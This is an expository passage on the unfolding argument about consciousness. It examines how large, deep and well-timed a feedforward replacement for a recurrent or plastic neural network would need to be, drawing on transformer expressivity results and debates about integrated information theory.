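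If a recurrent network with n units computes a function in T steps, the chain computes the same function with n × T units. So the functions that matter here always have a replacement of moderate size if the builder accepts enough layers. Most functions of 300 bits need astronomically many threshold units at any depth, because there are 2 to the power of 2³⁰⁰ such functions and far fewer small networks. This counting argument does not support the size objection, which concerns only functions that a recurrent network computes.

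### Combining steps in pairs

Pairwise combination also works beyond the odd-even function. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses it to give every finite-state machine a feedforward replacement whose depth grows only with the logarithm of T.

The method is to treat each input as an instruction that gives the next state for every possible current state. For the odd-even unit, a 1 means "flip" and a 0 means "keep". Two successive instructions can be merged into one without knowing which state the unit is in. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, merging in pairs gives flip, keep, keep, flip. A second round gives flip, flip, and a third gives keep, so the unit ends in the state it started in. Eight steps therefore take three rounds of merging. By the same method, 300 steps take nine rounds, and 80 years of one-millisecond steps, about 2.5 trillion,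 take 42.

Liu and colleagues built their replacements as transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer receives a whole sequence at once, and each layer has a group of units for every position. A mechanism called attention lets each group use information from other positions. Information passes through the layers in one direction, so a single pass contains no loops.

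The number of layers can be small even for very long sequences. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that 4⌈log₂ T⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, are enough to decide whether a sequence of length T takes a given finite-state machine to an accepting state. That comes to 41 layers for 300 inputs, 93 for an hour at one input per millisecond, and 173 for 80 years at the same rate. But each of those 173 layers would have 2.5 trillion groups of units, one per input, so the total size of the network still grows slightly faster than the duration.

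Attention also needs a way to tell positions apart, and labelling 2.5 trillion positions takes 42 bits. Liu and colleagues store the label in very precise numbers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a version that instead spreads the label over more units using low-precision numbers, so the width of each group grows with the logarithm of T.

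The number of states has a larger effect on the replacement's size. An instruction for a machine with |Q| states is a list of |Q| destinations, so in Liu and colleagues' construction one measure of width grows with |Q| and another with |Q|². A network of n on/off units has 2ⁿ states. For ten units running for 1,024 steps, the chain needs 10,240 units in 1,024 layers. Pairwise merging needs only ten rounds, but its 1,023 merged instructions together contain about a million destinations. Each extra unit in the original network adds 1,024 units to the chain and doubles the length of every instruction. If a brain were a network of 86 billion on/off neurons, a single instruction would list 2 to the power of 86 billion destinations. The general shortcut therefore suits a machine with few states and a long run, but is useless for a brain.

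Some networks with vast numbers of states have smaller shortcuts because their activity follows a simple pattern. One example is a network of 300 units joined by one-way connections, in which each active unit activates its neighbours at the next step and then stays on. It may take 299 steps to find out whether activity starting at one unit ever reaches another. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a 36-layer transformer that answers this question. It first finds every pair of units joined by a path of at most two connections, then four, then eight, and so on. It needs 27 million (300³) extra positions to store intermediate results, which is a lot for 300 units but far fewer than the network's 2³⁰⁰ possible states.

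Some recurrent networks probably have no feedforward replacement that is both small and shallow. A recurrent network can evaluate a logic circuit gate by gate, with each result depending on earlier ones. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, transformers of logarithmic depth cannot evaluate such circuits in general unless two standard classes of problems, NC and P, are the same. If they are the same, a manageable number of processors working in parallel could drastically shorten every efficient computation. Most computer scientists doubt this, but nobody has disproved it.

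### How far the number of layers can fall

For some machines, the number of layers need not grow with T. Liu and colleagues showed that one transformer layer can handle the odd-even function, and that two can track a walker who moves left or right along a row with a wall at each end. They extended the result to every machine that can be built from counters and resettable memories without feedback between the parts. But their general construction needs an enormous width, which can include |Q| raised to a power that grows like 2 to the |Q|.

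Machines that rearrange objects can be harder to replace. Suppose that five cups stand in a row, each input rearranges them, and the output is their current order. A recurrent network only has to remember which of the 120 possible orders the cups are in. Liu and colleagues showed that a feedforward network with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only as a power of T cannot reproduce this output, unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal. Researchers expect them to differ, in which case the width of a network with a fixed number of layers must grow faster than any power of T.

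Merrill and Sabharwal tested how this works out in training. They used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, and trained transformers on 100 million sequences. Some networks varied in depth from 6 to 24 layers with the width fixed at 512, while others varied in width from 128 to 1,024 with the depth fixed at 6. For each size, they recorded the furthest position at which the best network was still at least 95 per cent accurate. The results closely followed two formulas, where d is depth, w is width and n is the length handled:

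d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 and n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7.

Handling sequences twice as long took about five more layers, whereas doubling the width added only about seven positions to the length a network could handle. The first formula gives 24 layers for a sequence of 300 inputs. The second gives a width of about 200 trillion for a six-layer network, but it extrapolates far beyond the four widths tested. It also estimates the width at which training succeeds, not the smallest width that could work. The theorem behind the experiment is weaker than the trend, since it establishes only faster-than-polynomial growth, and only if the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ is true.

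Neither conjecture had been settled by early December 2026. In November the AI company Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a long-sought lower bound for circuits that only add and multiply. But Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary logic circuits, and that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he writes about the general difficulty in the context of the better-known P versus NP problem, where proving that no efficient method exists would require showing, among other things, that every possible set of neural-network weights fails.

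The feedforward replacement in the unfolding argument provably needs exponential size if it is a lookup table or a shallow circuit of AND and OR gates. Shallow networks of more realistic units are conjectured, with good support, to need exponential size for certain functions. The chain of copies does not need exponential size.

### Using the same parts again

Each of the 2.5 trillion copies in the lifetime chain does the same job, so an engineer who saw the plans would probably ask why two wouldn't be enough. Copy A could pass its state to copy B, which would apply the next input and pass the result back to A. The pair could continue like this for 80 years with a total mass of 2.8 kilograms.

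Activity in A at one step now influences A two steps later through B, which forms a loop. Wiping A before each handover does not remove the loop, because the information comes back from B. A ring of a thousand copies would have the same loop with a longer delay. Sending the last copy's state back to the first therefore saves material only by making the network recurrent again, so its Φ is no longer guaranteed to be zero.

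A feedforward chain allows some kinds of reuse. Each copy can work at every step without creating a loop, because nothing it sends comes back to it. The copies can also share a design, so the instructions for building the chain are hardly longer than those for building one copy. They only need to add the number of copies and how to connect them. Liu and colleagues' transformers use the same weights at every position, which also shortens the network's description but doesn't reduce the number of units a physical version would need.

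Merrill and Sabharwal's main construction goes further by reusing the same block of layers about log₂ T times. They point out that with a fixed number of repetitions, it is equivalent to an ordinary transformer in which some layers are identical. This equivalence holds for the calculation, but the physical device could take two forms. A builder could make a separate block for each repetition, which gives a device with no loops, or feed the block's output back into the same block, which creates a loop.

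The same distinction applies to any feedforward network that runs on an ordinary computer. The processor calculates one layer, stores the results in memory, and uses the same circuits to calculate the next, so the machine contains many loops even though a diagram of the network has none. Integrated information theory assigns consciousness to physical systems, so a defender of the theory can reject a compact computer as an example of a system without loops. To meet that objection, a critic has to describe a device in which each layer has its own circuits, and such a device can't save space by reusing them.

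### Networks that nobody could realistically unfold

van Bergen and Kriegeskorte turn this cost into a distinction between kinds of recurrent network. They call a network realistic if it can operate under the constraints that apply to it. For an animal, the network must fit in the brain and must not need more layers or processing steps than the animal can accommodate. For an engineer, available hardware must be able to train and run it. Some realistic recurrent networks are still realistic after unfolding, but others become too deep or need too many connections. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte find the latter especially interesting because, in practice, no feedforward network can take their place.

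A whole human brain belongs to this class because a skull has no room for even a second copy, but a small part of a brain might not. If a region makes up a three-hundredth of the brain's mass, a chain that matches it for 300 milliseconds weighs as much as one brain. The chain would not fit in the head alongside the rest of the brain, but it could fit on a table. Whether a network is realistic to unfold therefore depends on its size, how long its memory lasts and where the replacement has to go.

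Engineers already use some feedforward networks that resemble unfolded recurrent ones. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe work by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, which are very deep feedforward networks for recognising images. A residual network is equivalent to a recurrent one if certain layers share the same weights, and networks trained with shared weights performed about as well as those without. A recurrent version would have needed fewer parts, but the feedforward version was still practical.

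A recurrent network can have fewer parts than a feedforward one without doing less computation. The recurrent image classifier that runs for longer on hard images could replace several feedforward networks of different sizes, but it only matched a feedforward network's accuracy when both used the same number of arithmetic operations on average. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte also note that a deep feedforward network can be compressed into a recurrent one only if repeating the same operation is useful for the task.

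Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, tested what recurrence contributes when networks are about the same size. They made up grammars at seven levels of complexity, from simple ones that restricted which letters could stand next to each other to harder ones that made letters at distant positions depend on one another. For each grammar, they generated 500 twelve-letter strings that obeyed the rules and 500 that broke them, and trained networks to tell the two apart. The networks were feedforward, plain recurrent or gated recurrent, with adjustable gates like those in long short-term memory networks. They had one to three hidden layers and sizes from 32 to 512. Some were also laminated, meaning their hidden layers were split into separate channels that joined only at the end.

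After statistical adjustment for size and other differences, gated recurrent networks did best on all seven grammars. They beat feedforward networks by 0.7 to 2 percentage points on the four simplest grammars and by 2.8 to 3.7 points on the three hardest. On the hardest grammar, they classified 96.5 per cent of new strings correctly, compared with 92.8 per cent for feedforward networks. Plain recurrent networks did worse than feedforward ones on five grammars and about equally well on the other two, which Voudouris and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training them. Lamination made little difference and was a slight disadvantage on the harder grammars.

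These results give only modest support to the view that loops save resources. The feedforward networks received all twelve letters at once, so the task did not test memory, the ability that requires the most resources in a loop-free network. The control for size may also be imperfect, because the paper describes the range of 32 to 512 as a number of neurons in one place and of connections in another. If it refers to neurons, the gated networks had an advantage, because each gated unit has several times as many adjustable weights as a plain one. The experiment also measured what networks of a given size can learn, not how much larger a feedforward network must be to copy a particular recurrent one.

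### Why brains have loops

If feedforward networks can do whatever recurrent ones do, it is not obvious why brains evolved loops. Colin Klein's answer, in *Explaining Neural Transitions through Resource Constraints* (2022), is that brains operate under intense competition for resources, and that evolution can favour recurrence when it makes better use of what an animal already has. An animal with loops and one without may have similar abilities at first, but their descendants can evolve in very different directions. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note that a compact recurrent circuit needs less space, wiring and energy, and has fewer connection strengths for the genome to specify or the animal to learn.

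Doerig and colleagues use this efficiency to explain away the apparent link between consciousness and recurrence. In their view, brains have loops because their processing has to fit inside a skull. Integrating information efficiently also gives a brain a high Φ, so Φ may correlate with consciousness in humans without being identical to it. This would explain why measures inspired by integrated information theory can help to distinguish waking from coma even if the theory is false.

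Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, who are proponents of the theory, accept that a feedforward system could do the same things as an integrated one without being conscious, but argue that the integrated system needs fewer units and connections. Evolution should therefore favour integrated systems when units and connections are tightly limited. Since the theory holds that integrated systems are conscious, this would explain why consciousness evolved even if it makes no difference to behaviour.

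Both accounts predict that animals with complicated lives and small heads will have highly recurrent brains, so finding such brains does not favour either. Loops save space, which explains why brains have them but not whether they make the animal conscious. But Doerig and colleagues point out that feedforward networks are more efficient for recognising images. If they are right, the same pressure for efficiency that produced integrated circuits elsewhere in the brain could have produced feedforward ones for parts of vision. Integrated information theory implies that those feedforward circuits would contribute nothing to what the animal sees.

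## Whether the replacement can respond at the right time

A loop-free replacement could give every correct answer but at different times from the original. The delay depends on how the builder removes the loops, and a network with trillions of layers can answer with less delay than one with forty.

### Three demands on timing

Suppose a volunteer watches a ten-second film and presses a button whenever a face appears. The weakest requirement is that a replacement give the right answer by detecting the same faces. A stricter requirement is that it give the right answer at the right moment, so if the volunteer presses 400 milliseconds after a face appears, the replacement must too. The strictest is that it give the right sequence of answers while input is still arriving. It must then keep responding on time without access to the rest of the film, and its presses may change what comes next, for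 instance by making the film skip ahead.

A network that receives the whole film as one long list of numbers can give the right answers, but not on time. It might correctly list presses at 2.4 seconds and 7.1 seconds, but only after the film had ended, so the first press would come more than seven seconds late. The networks in Hornik and colleagues' feedforward theorem work this way, as do transformers that take in a complete sequence at once.

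General claims that feedforward and recurrent networks are equivalent often don't address timing. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) says the equivalence means there are no tasks that only recurrent networks can solve. It adds that equivalent networks can still differ in important ways in their implementation, and response time can be one of those differences. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* distinguishes tasks where the input enters at the first step and the answer comes at the last from tasks that depend on a network's activity at every step. Two networks can give the same answers on every task of the first kind and still differ at the steps in between.

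A feedforward network must have past inputs available together with the current one to respond while input is arriving. A row of nodes can store the past inputs, but the additional layers that compute a response from them take time.

### Extra layers and late answers

In the example in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the feedforward system has more layers than the recurrent one it imitates, because later layers have to combine the stored states. If every layer took as long as a step of the original, the output would come too late. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi therefore assumed that signals travel from the first layer to the second hidden layer faster than they travel between elements of the recurrent system. The four-step match between the two systems depends on this assumption.

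If a signal must cross m extra layers in the time the original network takes for one step, each of the m + 1 crossings must be m + 1 times as fast. This is easy to assume in a diagram but harder to achieve with neurons. Cao and Van Hooser (2022) list properties of neuronal circuits that seem to rule out fast, precise computation across layers: they have no obvious clock, cell membranes filter electrical signals, and synapses are relatively slow.

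Without the speed-up, the answers are late by a constant amount. The delay does not build up, because each layer can start on a new input as soon as it has passed on the last one. In an experiment that compares reaction times between conditions, a constant delay cancels out. It matters more when outputs affect later inputs. For example, if a driver's steering corrections all came a fifth of a second late, the car would take a different path, and the driver would soon have a different view of the road.

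The chain of copies avoids the delay. The current input enters the last copy directly, so it can influence the output as soon as it would in the original network. An input from five steps ago has passed through five more copies, but it has had five steps in which to do so. A longer chain adds depth only between past inputs and the output, and no copy has to work faster than the original network.

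Shallower replacements lose this advantage, even though they have far fewer layers than the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer for finite-state machines needs 41 layers for 300 inputs. If each layer took a millisecond, the answer would come about 41 milliseconds after the final input. To answer within one millisecond, each layer would have to finish in about 24 microseconds. A builder who merges steps to reduce the number of layers therefore has to accept a delay or use faster parts.

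### Getting the input to every copy

The chain has its own timing problem because every copy has to receive the current input, which takes time to travel through the wiring. The next table shows how long a signal takes to cross chains of brain copies of different sizes, at the speed of light and at 100 metres per second, the speed of a fast nerve fibre.

| Duration of the match | Width of the chain | Light | Nerve fibre |
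|---|---|---|---|
| 300 milliseconds | 0.75 m | 2.5 nanoseconds | 7.5 milliseconds |
| 1 hour | 17 m | 57 nanoseconds | 170 milliseconds |
| 80 years | 1.5 km | 5 microseconds | 15 seconds |

If the original network changes state once per millisecond, a signal travelling at the speed of light reaches every copy in time, even in the lifetime chain. Nerve fibres are too slow even for the smallest chain in the table, and in the largest they would deliver the input 15,000 steps late.

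However, only the last copy needs the input immediately. The copy before it prepares a state that the last copy uses at the next step, and copies further back have even longer before their work affects the output. The builder can therefore feed the input to the last copy first and relay it backwards from copy to copy, while the states travel forwards. Each copy then runs slightly behind the one after it. The output is still on time if one step is long enough for the input to reach the neighbouring copy, for that copy to update, and for its new state to come back. The relay line carries only the input, so it does not create a loop.

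With this arrangement, the distance between neighbouring copies matters, but the total width of the chain no longer does. In the lifetime chain, with signals travelling at the speed of light, the first copy would run about a quarter of an hour behind the last, which would do no harm because its results have 80 years to reach the output. Copies of a whole brain would be about 11 centimetres apart. A signal in a fast nerve fibre takes 1.1 milliseconds to cover that distance, so a chain wired entirely with nerve fibres would still miss a one-millisecond deadline. Copies of a region with a three-hundredth of the brain's mass would be less than 2 centimetres apart. A signal at 100 metres per second could go there and back in about a third of a millisecond, leaving the rest of the step for the update.

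### Reaction times and changing outputs

In *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, Marius Usher of Tel Aviv University argues more generally that work on universal approximation does not establish a robust equivalence between feedforward and recurrent networks. In the abstract of his 2021 seminar, he suggests that the equivalence "may only apply to static functions between input/output layers" and not to temporal patterns.

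Feedforward networks approximate functions, whereas recurrent networks approximate dynamical systems. A recurrent network may respond differently to the same input as its state changes, and may stay active with no input. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019) describes recurrent networks as universal approximators of dynamical systems, yet also states that any recurrent network can be unfolded along time into a feedforward one. These claims are compatible because, if a deterministic network starts from a known state, its output at each step is a function of the inputs up to that step. Over any finite period, a temporal pattern is therefore a list of such functions. The unfolded network is a chain of copies of the original, and it computes these functions in order, each at its own step.

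Doerig and colleagues describe a masking experiment in which an arrow appears briefly before a second arrow that can make it invisible. Participants report which way the second arrow points, and they respond faster when both arrows point the same way, even if they were not conscious of the first. Any replacement for a participant has to reproduce this difference in speed as well as the answers.

A toy version of the task has a single unit that adds up its inputs and triggers a button press when the total reaches 5. A hidden arrow first contributes 2 if it agrees with the visible arrow and −2 if it conflicts. The visible arrow contributes 1 at each step after that. The press comes at step 4 when the arrows agree and at step 8 when they conflict. A chain of eight copies of the unit triggers the press at the same steps.

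With only five copies, the chain produces the press for conflicting arrows at step 6, because the misleading arrow has dropped out of its window by then. With four copies, it never produces that press, because four inputs of 1 can't add up to 5. In this example, a feedforward network gets reaction times wrong only when its horizon is too short.

Binocular rivalry is a harder test because the viewer's report keeps switching while the two pictures stay the same. A chain of copies can reproduce the switches because the last copy's state reflects one more update to the starting state at each step. If the original would have switched after 2,300 updates, the chain switches at step 2,300. One minute of rivalry at one step per millisecond takes 60,000 copies. Those would weigh 84 tonnes if each is a whole brain, or 280 kilograms if the switching depends only on a region with 1/300 of the brain's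 mass. Usher's objection succeeds only after the minute ends, when the chain has passed its horizon.

Neuroscientists also study feedforward networks as generators of timed behaviour. *Flexibility in motor timing constrains the topology and dynamics of pattern generator* examines such networks, including synfire chains, in which each group of neurons fires together and sets off the next. The group currently firing indicates how much time has passed since the start, so connections from different groups to the muscles can produce a sequence of movements from a single trigger. If each link took 10 milliseconds, a hundred links would time a one-second sequence, and a longer song or movement would need more.

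A feedforward network can also produce changing output when its input changes. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* trained model networks to return an arm to a target after a force had pushed it away. A network retrained without recurrent connections moved the arm in much the same way, and activity in its output layer still followed rotating patterns, at about 1.0 and 0.74 cycles per second. The network had no internal loop, but its commands moved the arm, which changed the sensory signals that shaped its next commands. The experiment therefore shows that a controller can produce movements with a complex time course without internal loops, but not that it could do so without feedback from the body.

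Usher also appeals to findings from cognitive neuroscience, including evidence that top-down and bottom-up processes interact when people control their behaviour flexibly. Such findings can show how brains achieve flexible control, but not that this is the only way to achieve it. In *Recurrent Network Dynamics; a Link between Form and Motion*, a recurrent model fitted the data and generalised to new samples, while the feedforward model tested against it did not. But the paper warns against inferring that recurrence is necessary, because a different feedforward network could perform as well. It bases this on the universal approximation theorem, which doesn't cover when outputs occur, but the chain of copies supports the same conclusion for timed responses within a finite period.

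### Discrete moments and the experience of time

Another objection concerns how long an experience lasts. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, argue that discrete time is at the core of the dispute over unfolding. In the unfolding argument, a system receives an input at time t and gives an output at a later time t′. Kent and Wittmann accept that feedforward and recurrent systems can both do this, differing in how they do it rather than when. But they object that an account made up of such moments leaves out the experience of time passing.

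Kent and Wittmann distinguish two kinds of moment. A functional moment is a unit of unconscious processing that lasts up to a few hundred milliseconds, and events within it have no before or after. An experienced moment lasts up to a few seconds and contains events in order. For example, someone listening to the song "Hey Jude" hears "Hey" come before "Jude", but also hears the phrase as a whole. People can tap along to a regular beat effortlessly, and most accurately, when the beats are no more than three seconds apart, which is evidence for the longer timescale. *The extended present* (White, 2021) also notes that several authors have proposed a subjective present covering a few seconds of recent information. Kent and Wittmann acknowledge that some researchers deny that experience has a fairly fixed span of this kind.

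Kent and Wittmann's criticism applies to both sides of the dispute. Proponents of integrated information theory have estimated that a conscious instant lasts from a few tens to a few hundred milliseconds, and they calculate Φ for one point in time. Two of the unfolding argument's proponents, Doerig and Michael Herzog, have argued elsewhere that the brain encodes motion as a static label, much as it encodes colour. On their view, an experience of motion does not extend in time but only seems to. Kent and Wittmann reply that a theory of consciousness has to explain why it seems to.

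But the unfolding argument does not depend on this view of perception. A time step in a chain of copies is a unit of calculation, and it can be a millisecond or less, however long an experience lasts. With one-millisecond steps, a chain of 3,000 copies covers an experienced moment of three seconds. Whether any such step is short enough to capture a continuous brain is a separate problem.

Activity that lasts for seconds does not require loops either. Kent and Wittmann point to recordings in which brain activity continued for another 1,500 milliseconds after the initial burst that accompanied recognizing a stimulus. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward version of the global workspace in which each layer copies its content to the next, and other processes can read it at any layer. If each layer took one millisecond, 1,500 layers would keep the content available for 1,500 milliseconds.

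The chain can also reproduce behaviour that depends on a sense of time. Kent and Wittmann recommend studies in which people wait, with no stimulus, and then judge how much time has passed. If a volunteer waits five minutes and says it felt like ten, a chain with a horizon longer than the session produces the same words at the same moment. Any objection based on how the wait felt must therefore rest on something other than the volunteer's behaviour. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply to such objections that scientists can measure pure first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them.

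Kent and Wittmann suggest that integrated information theory could replace its point-in-time calculation with a measure that covers a period. This change alone would not answer the unfolding argument. Influence in a chain of copies runs one way, whether over one millisecond or three seconds. The chain would therefore still score zero if the new measure still required the parts of a system to affect one another.

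They also commend the temporospatial theory of consciousness, whose proponents measure how strongly brain activity at one time resembles activity at later times. A chain could match the original on that measure, because up to its horizon every unit in the last copy goes through the same sequence of activity as its counterpart in the original. But each state of the original helps to produce the next, whereas each state of the last copy comes from the copy before it and doesn't depend on the last copy's own previous state.

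One could argue that time cannot seem to flow for a system whose successive states are unconnected in this way. That would be a claim about causal structure, and the timing of the chain's responses does not bear on it. Integrated information theory also explains felt time by structure. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) attributes the feel of time to the causes and effects specified by a directed grid of units, assuming that the grid belongs to a larger complex, the theory's name for a system that is conscious as a whole. A chain of copies is also directed, but it does not belong to any complex, so the theory implies that the chain would feel nothing during the five-minute wait. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on function could hold that the wait would feel like ten minutes to the chain, as it did to the volunteer. On either view, the chain should report "ten minutes"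 in the same millisecond.

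## Learning, damage and stimulation while the network runs

The replacements described so far copy networks whose connections stay the same, but a brain's connections change while it works. Someone who learns a new name at breakfast responds differently to it at lunch, partly because first hearing it altered some of the synapses, or connections between neurons. Neuroscientists call such changes plasticity when a network's own activity causes them. A replacement with fixed connections would seem unable to reproduce their effects.

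### The objection from plasticity

O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger (2025), in *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, argue that rapid plasticity destroys the equivalence between recurrent and feedforward networks. Schurger helped write the original unfolding argument and defended it again in the 2022 reply by Herzog and colleagues. The 2025 paper's proofs cover, among other things, how a plastic network's history shapes it, how it responds to disturbance, how its complexity grows, and what resources a replacement would need. The three authors conclude that a static feedforward network cannot capture a neuronal system that is plastic and depends on its history.

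In a plastic network, activity changes the connections that determine the network's next response, whereas a network with fixed connections follows one rule throughout a run. *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism*, a Closer To Truth summary that Vikas O'Reilly-Shah verified in March 2026, concludes from this that no static feedforward network can stay equivalent to a plastic recurrent one "over unbounded time". A static network is one whose connections do not change after it is built.

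If a volunteer's synapses barely changed during a one-second masking trial, a feedforward replacement could ignore plasticity during that trial. But in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel cites evidence that neurons can come to respond to a particular place after a single trial, and that substantial plasticity can occur within seconds. A replacement for a whole session would therefore have to reproduce some learning.

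The weak point of the result is that it relies on unbounded time. The odd-even unit has fixed connections, yet no feedforward network of fixed size can match it indefinitely, so this kind of failure can occur without plasticity. Hoel also notes that the proofs don't fully separate the effect of plasticity from that of recurrence. He adds that many of them depend on limited resources, so they don't rule out an infinite static system that contains every possible history.

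O'Reilly-Shah and his co-authors claim only that the unfolding argument leaves researchers free to investigate whether consciousness requires plasticity, recurrence or any kind of process. This helps theories in which rapid plasticity matters for experience more than it helps integrated information theory, which doesn't require a conscious system to be learning, or even active. Albantakis and colleagues write that a system whose activity has stopped changing could still have an experience of "pure presence".

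### Connection strengths as part of the state

The connection strengths of a plastic network affect what it does next, so they are part of its state. Some models in physics and neuroscience already treat them this way. In *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, Clark and Abbott (2024) analysed recurrent networks in which the neurons' activity and connection strengths both change and influence each other.

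If h is the neurons' activity, W the list of connection strengths and x the input, a plastic network follows two rules:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), W(t−1), x(t)) and W(t) = G(h(t−1), W(t−1), x(t)).

F and G stay fixed as the strengths change, so the chain of copies can replace this network like any other, provided that each copy passes both h and W to the next.

The smallest example has one connection, of strength w, that multiplies an input x to predict a number y. In each lesson the network receives x and the correct y, and then corrects w by half the error:

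w′ = w + 0.5(y − wx)x.

Suppose w starts at 0 and x and y are both 1 in every lesson. The table compares the original with the last copy in a chain of three.

| Lesson | Original | Chain of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.875 |

The chain is exact for three lessons. After that, its last copy reflects only the three most recent lessons. The error is small here because every lesson is the same and each one halves the effect of the starting value. Seven copies would keep the error below 0.01 no matter how many such lessons followed.

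The result is very different if the lessons stop. When x is 0, the correction is also 0, so the original's connection acts as a latch, keeping its strength until another lesson changes it. After three lessons and three blank steps, that strength is still 0.875, but the chain's window contains only blanks and its last copy is back at 0.

Plasticity therefore does not by itself prevent a fixed replacement from working indefinitely, at least if small errors are acceptable. Whether the replacement can do so depends on how long the effects of learning last. In a doctoral thesis, Kozachkov derived constraints on plasticity rules under which a network's possible trajectories converge, so that the effect of its starting state fades. If the synaptic values converge along with the activity, a chain of fixed length can match the network however long it runs. Human learning often lasts much longer than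 this would allow, but the problem is again that the horizon is too short.

### What it costs to carry the weights

In the original network, w belongs to a connection. In the chain, it has to become a signal that one copy sends to the next, and a unit that merely adds up inputs through fixed connections cannot multiply one signal by another. A pair of units that square their inputs solves this problem:

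wx = ¼[(w + x)² − (w − x)²].

One unit squares the sum, another squares the difference, and a third subtracts one result from the other. All their connections have fixed strengths. If the units can only approximate squaring, each lesson introduces small errors. If the original network stores its values to a limited number of digits, ordinary logic gates can do the arithmetic exactly.

Each copy needs extra units to hold the synaptic values. The feedforward twin that He and colleagues construct for a network of n units has n(T + 1) units for a horizon of T steps, counting one layer for the starting state. For example, a network of four on/off neurons, each sending a connection to the other three, needs a twin of 44 units for a horizon of ten steps if its connections are fixed. If the twelve connections can change, and each strength takes eight binary digits, every layer must also carry 96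 on/off values. If those digits count as units of the kind the theorem covers, each layer has 100 units and the twin needs 1,100.

The increase would be greater for a brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses, more than a thousand for each neuron. If each synaptic value required its own unit as heavy as a neuron, each copy would weigh about 1.6 tonnes. The chain that matches a brain for 300 milliseconds would then weigh about 490 tonnes instead of 420 kilograms. Its weight would still grow only in proportion to how long it matches the brain.

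Networks can also grow new connections. *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Siegelmann, 2014) represents a new synapse as a connection whose strength changes from zero, and a dead cell as one whose connections all switch to zero. This method requires the builder to reserve a place for every connection that might form. Reserving one for every ordered pair of 86 billion neurons would take about 7 × 10²¹ values per copy, although the builder could leave out most pairs because those neurons could never reach each other.

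O'Reilly-Shah also uses plasticity to argue against integrated information theory. The theory's proponents calculate Φ from a table giving the probability of every next state for every current one. In his essay *Do Or Do Not. There Is No Be*, he argues that a plastic brain has no single table because learning keeps changing it. This is true if the table covers only the neurons' activity. A table that also covered the synaptic values would be vastly larger, but learning would move the brain from one of its states to another without changing the table.

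A supporter of the plasticity objection could still reply that a chain carrying synaptic values is itself plastic. According to Closer To Truth, O'Reilly-Shah thinks that any system able to keep up with a plastic network indefinitely must share its "process organization", and that a system with the same plastic trajectory would be conscious. The last copy in the chain goes through the same sequence of synaptic values up to its horizon, but no connection in the chain changes and no influence returns to its source. If O'Reilly-Shah accepted this chain as conscious, he would have to give up the idea that consciousness requires loops. If he rejected it, he would deny consciousness to a system that learns, answers and reports exactly as the original does for the whole experiment, which brings back the original dilemma.

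Another reason he doubts that an exact match could occur is that a brain's future inputs are unpredictable. The brain continually interacts with its surroundings, so nobody can list its inputs beforehand. The chain doesn't need such a list, because it is correct for any inputs up to its horizon.

### Learning without changing connections

When x is always 1, the one-weight learning rule reduces to w′ = 0.5w + 0.5y. After three lessons with correct answers y₁, y₂ and y₃, starting from zero, the strength is

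w = 0.5y₃ + 0.25y₂ + 0.125y₁.

A feedforward network that passes the last three answers along a row of units can compute this sum through three connections with strengths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Its predictions improve over the three lessons exactly as the plastic original's do, although its connections never change.

Trained networks can do something similar with harder material. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained recurrent networks on many learning problems and then froze the connections. They gave the frozen network examples of an unfamiliar function one at a time, each with the correct answer to the previous example. Its predictions improved as it saw more examples, and it stored what it had learned in its activity. The network had loops, so the experiment shows that learning can happen without changing connections, but not that it can happen without loops.

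A deployed large language model has fixed weights, and each pass through its layers runs in one direction, but it can pick up a new word or rule from examples earlier in the conversation. As Hoel explains, this is possible because the whole conversation so far is part of the input to each pass. The surrounding software feeds the model's output back into its input, so the loop lies outside the network.

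Hoel calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, leaving aside randomness and changes that inputs did not cause. A learner is not static, so he argues that no static system can replace it in a test of learning. Giving a static system a stored history doesn't help, in his view, because the system then receives a different kind of input than the learner does. He also rejects swapping in a new static network after each lesson, because someone has to keep examining the learner to know which network to swap in.

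These objections work against a lookup table that responds only to the current input, but not against the chain of copies, which receives the same inputs as the learner and keeps the recent past in its activity. The chain can give different outputs for the same current input, so by Hoel's definition it is not static, even though its connections are fixed. The odd-even unit is not static either, since an input of 1 turns it on at one time and off at another. Hoel's definition separates systems with memory from those without it, and a feedforward network can have memory for a limited time. Hoel accepts that his results do not rule out every substitute for a learning system.

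### Whether plasticity exceeds what a computer can do

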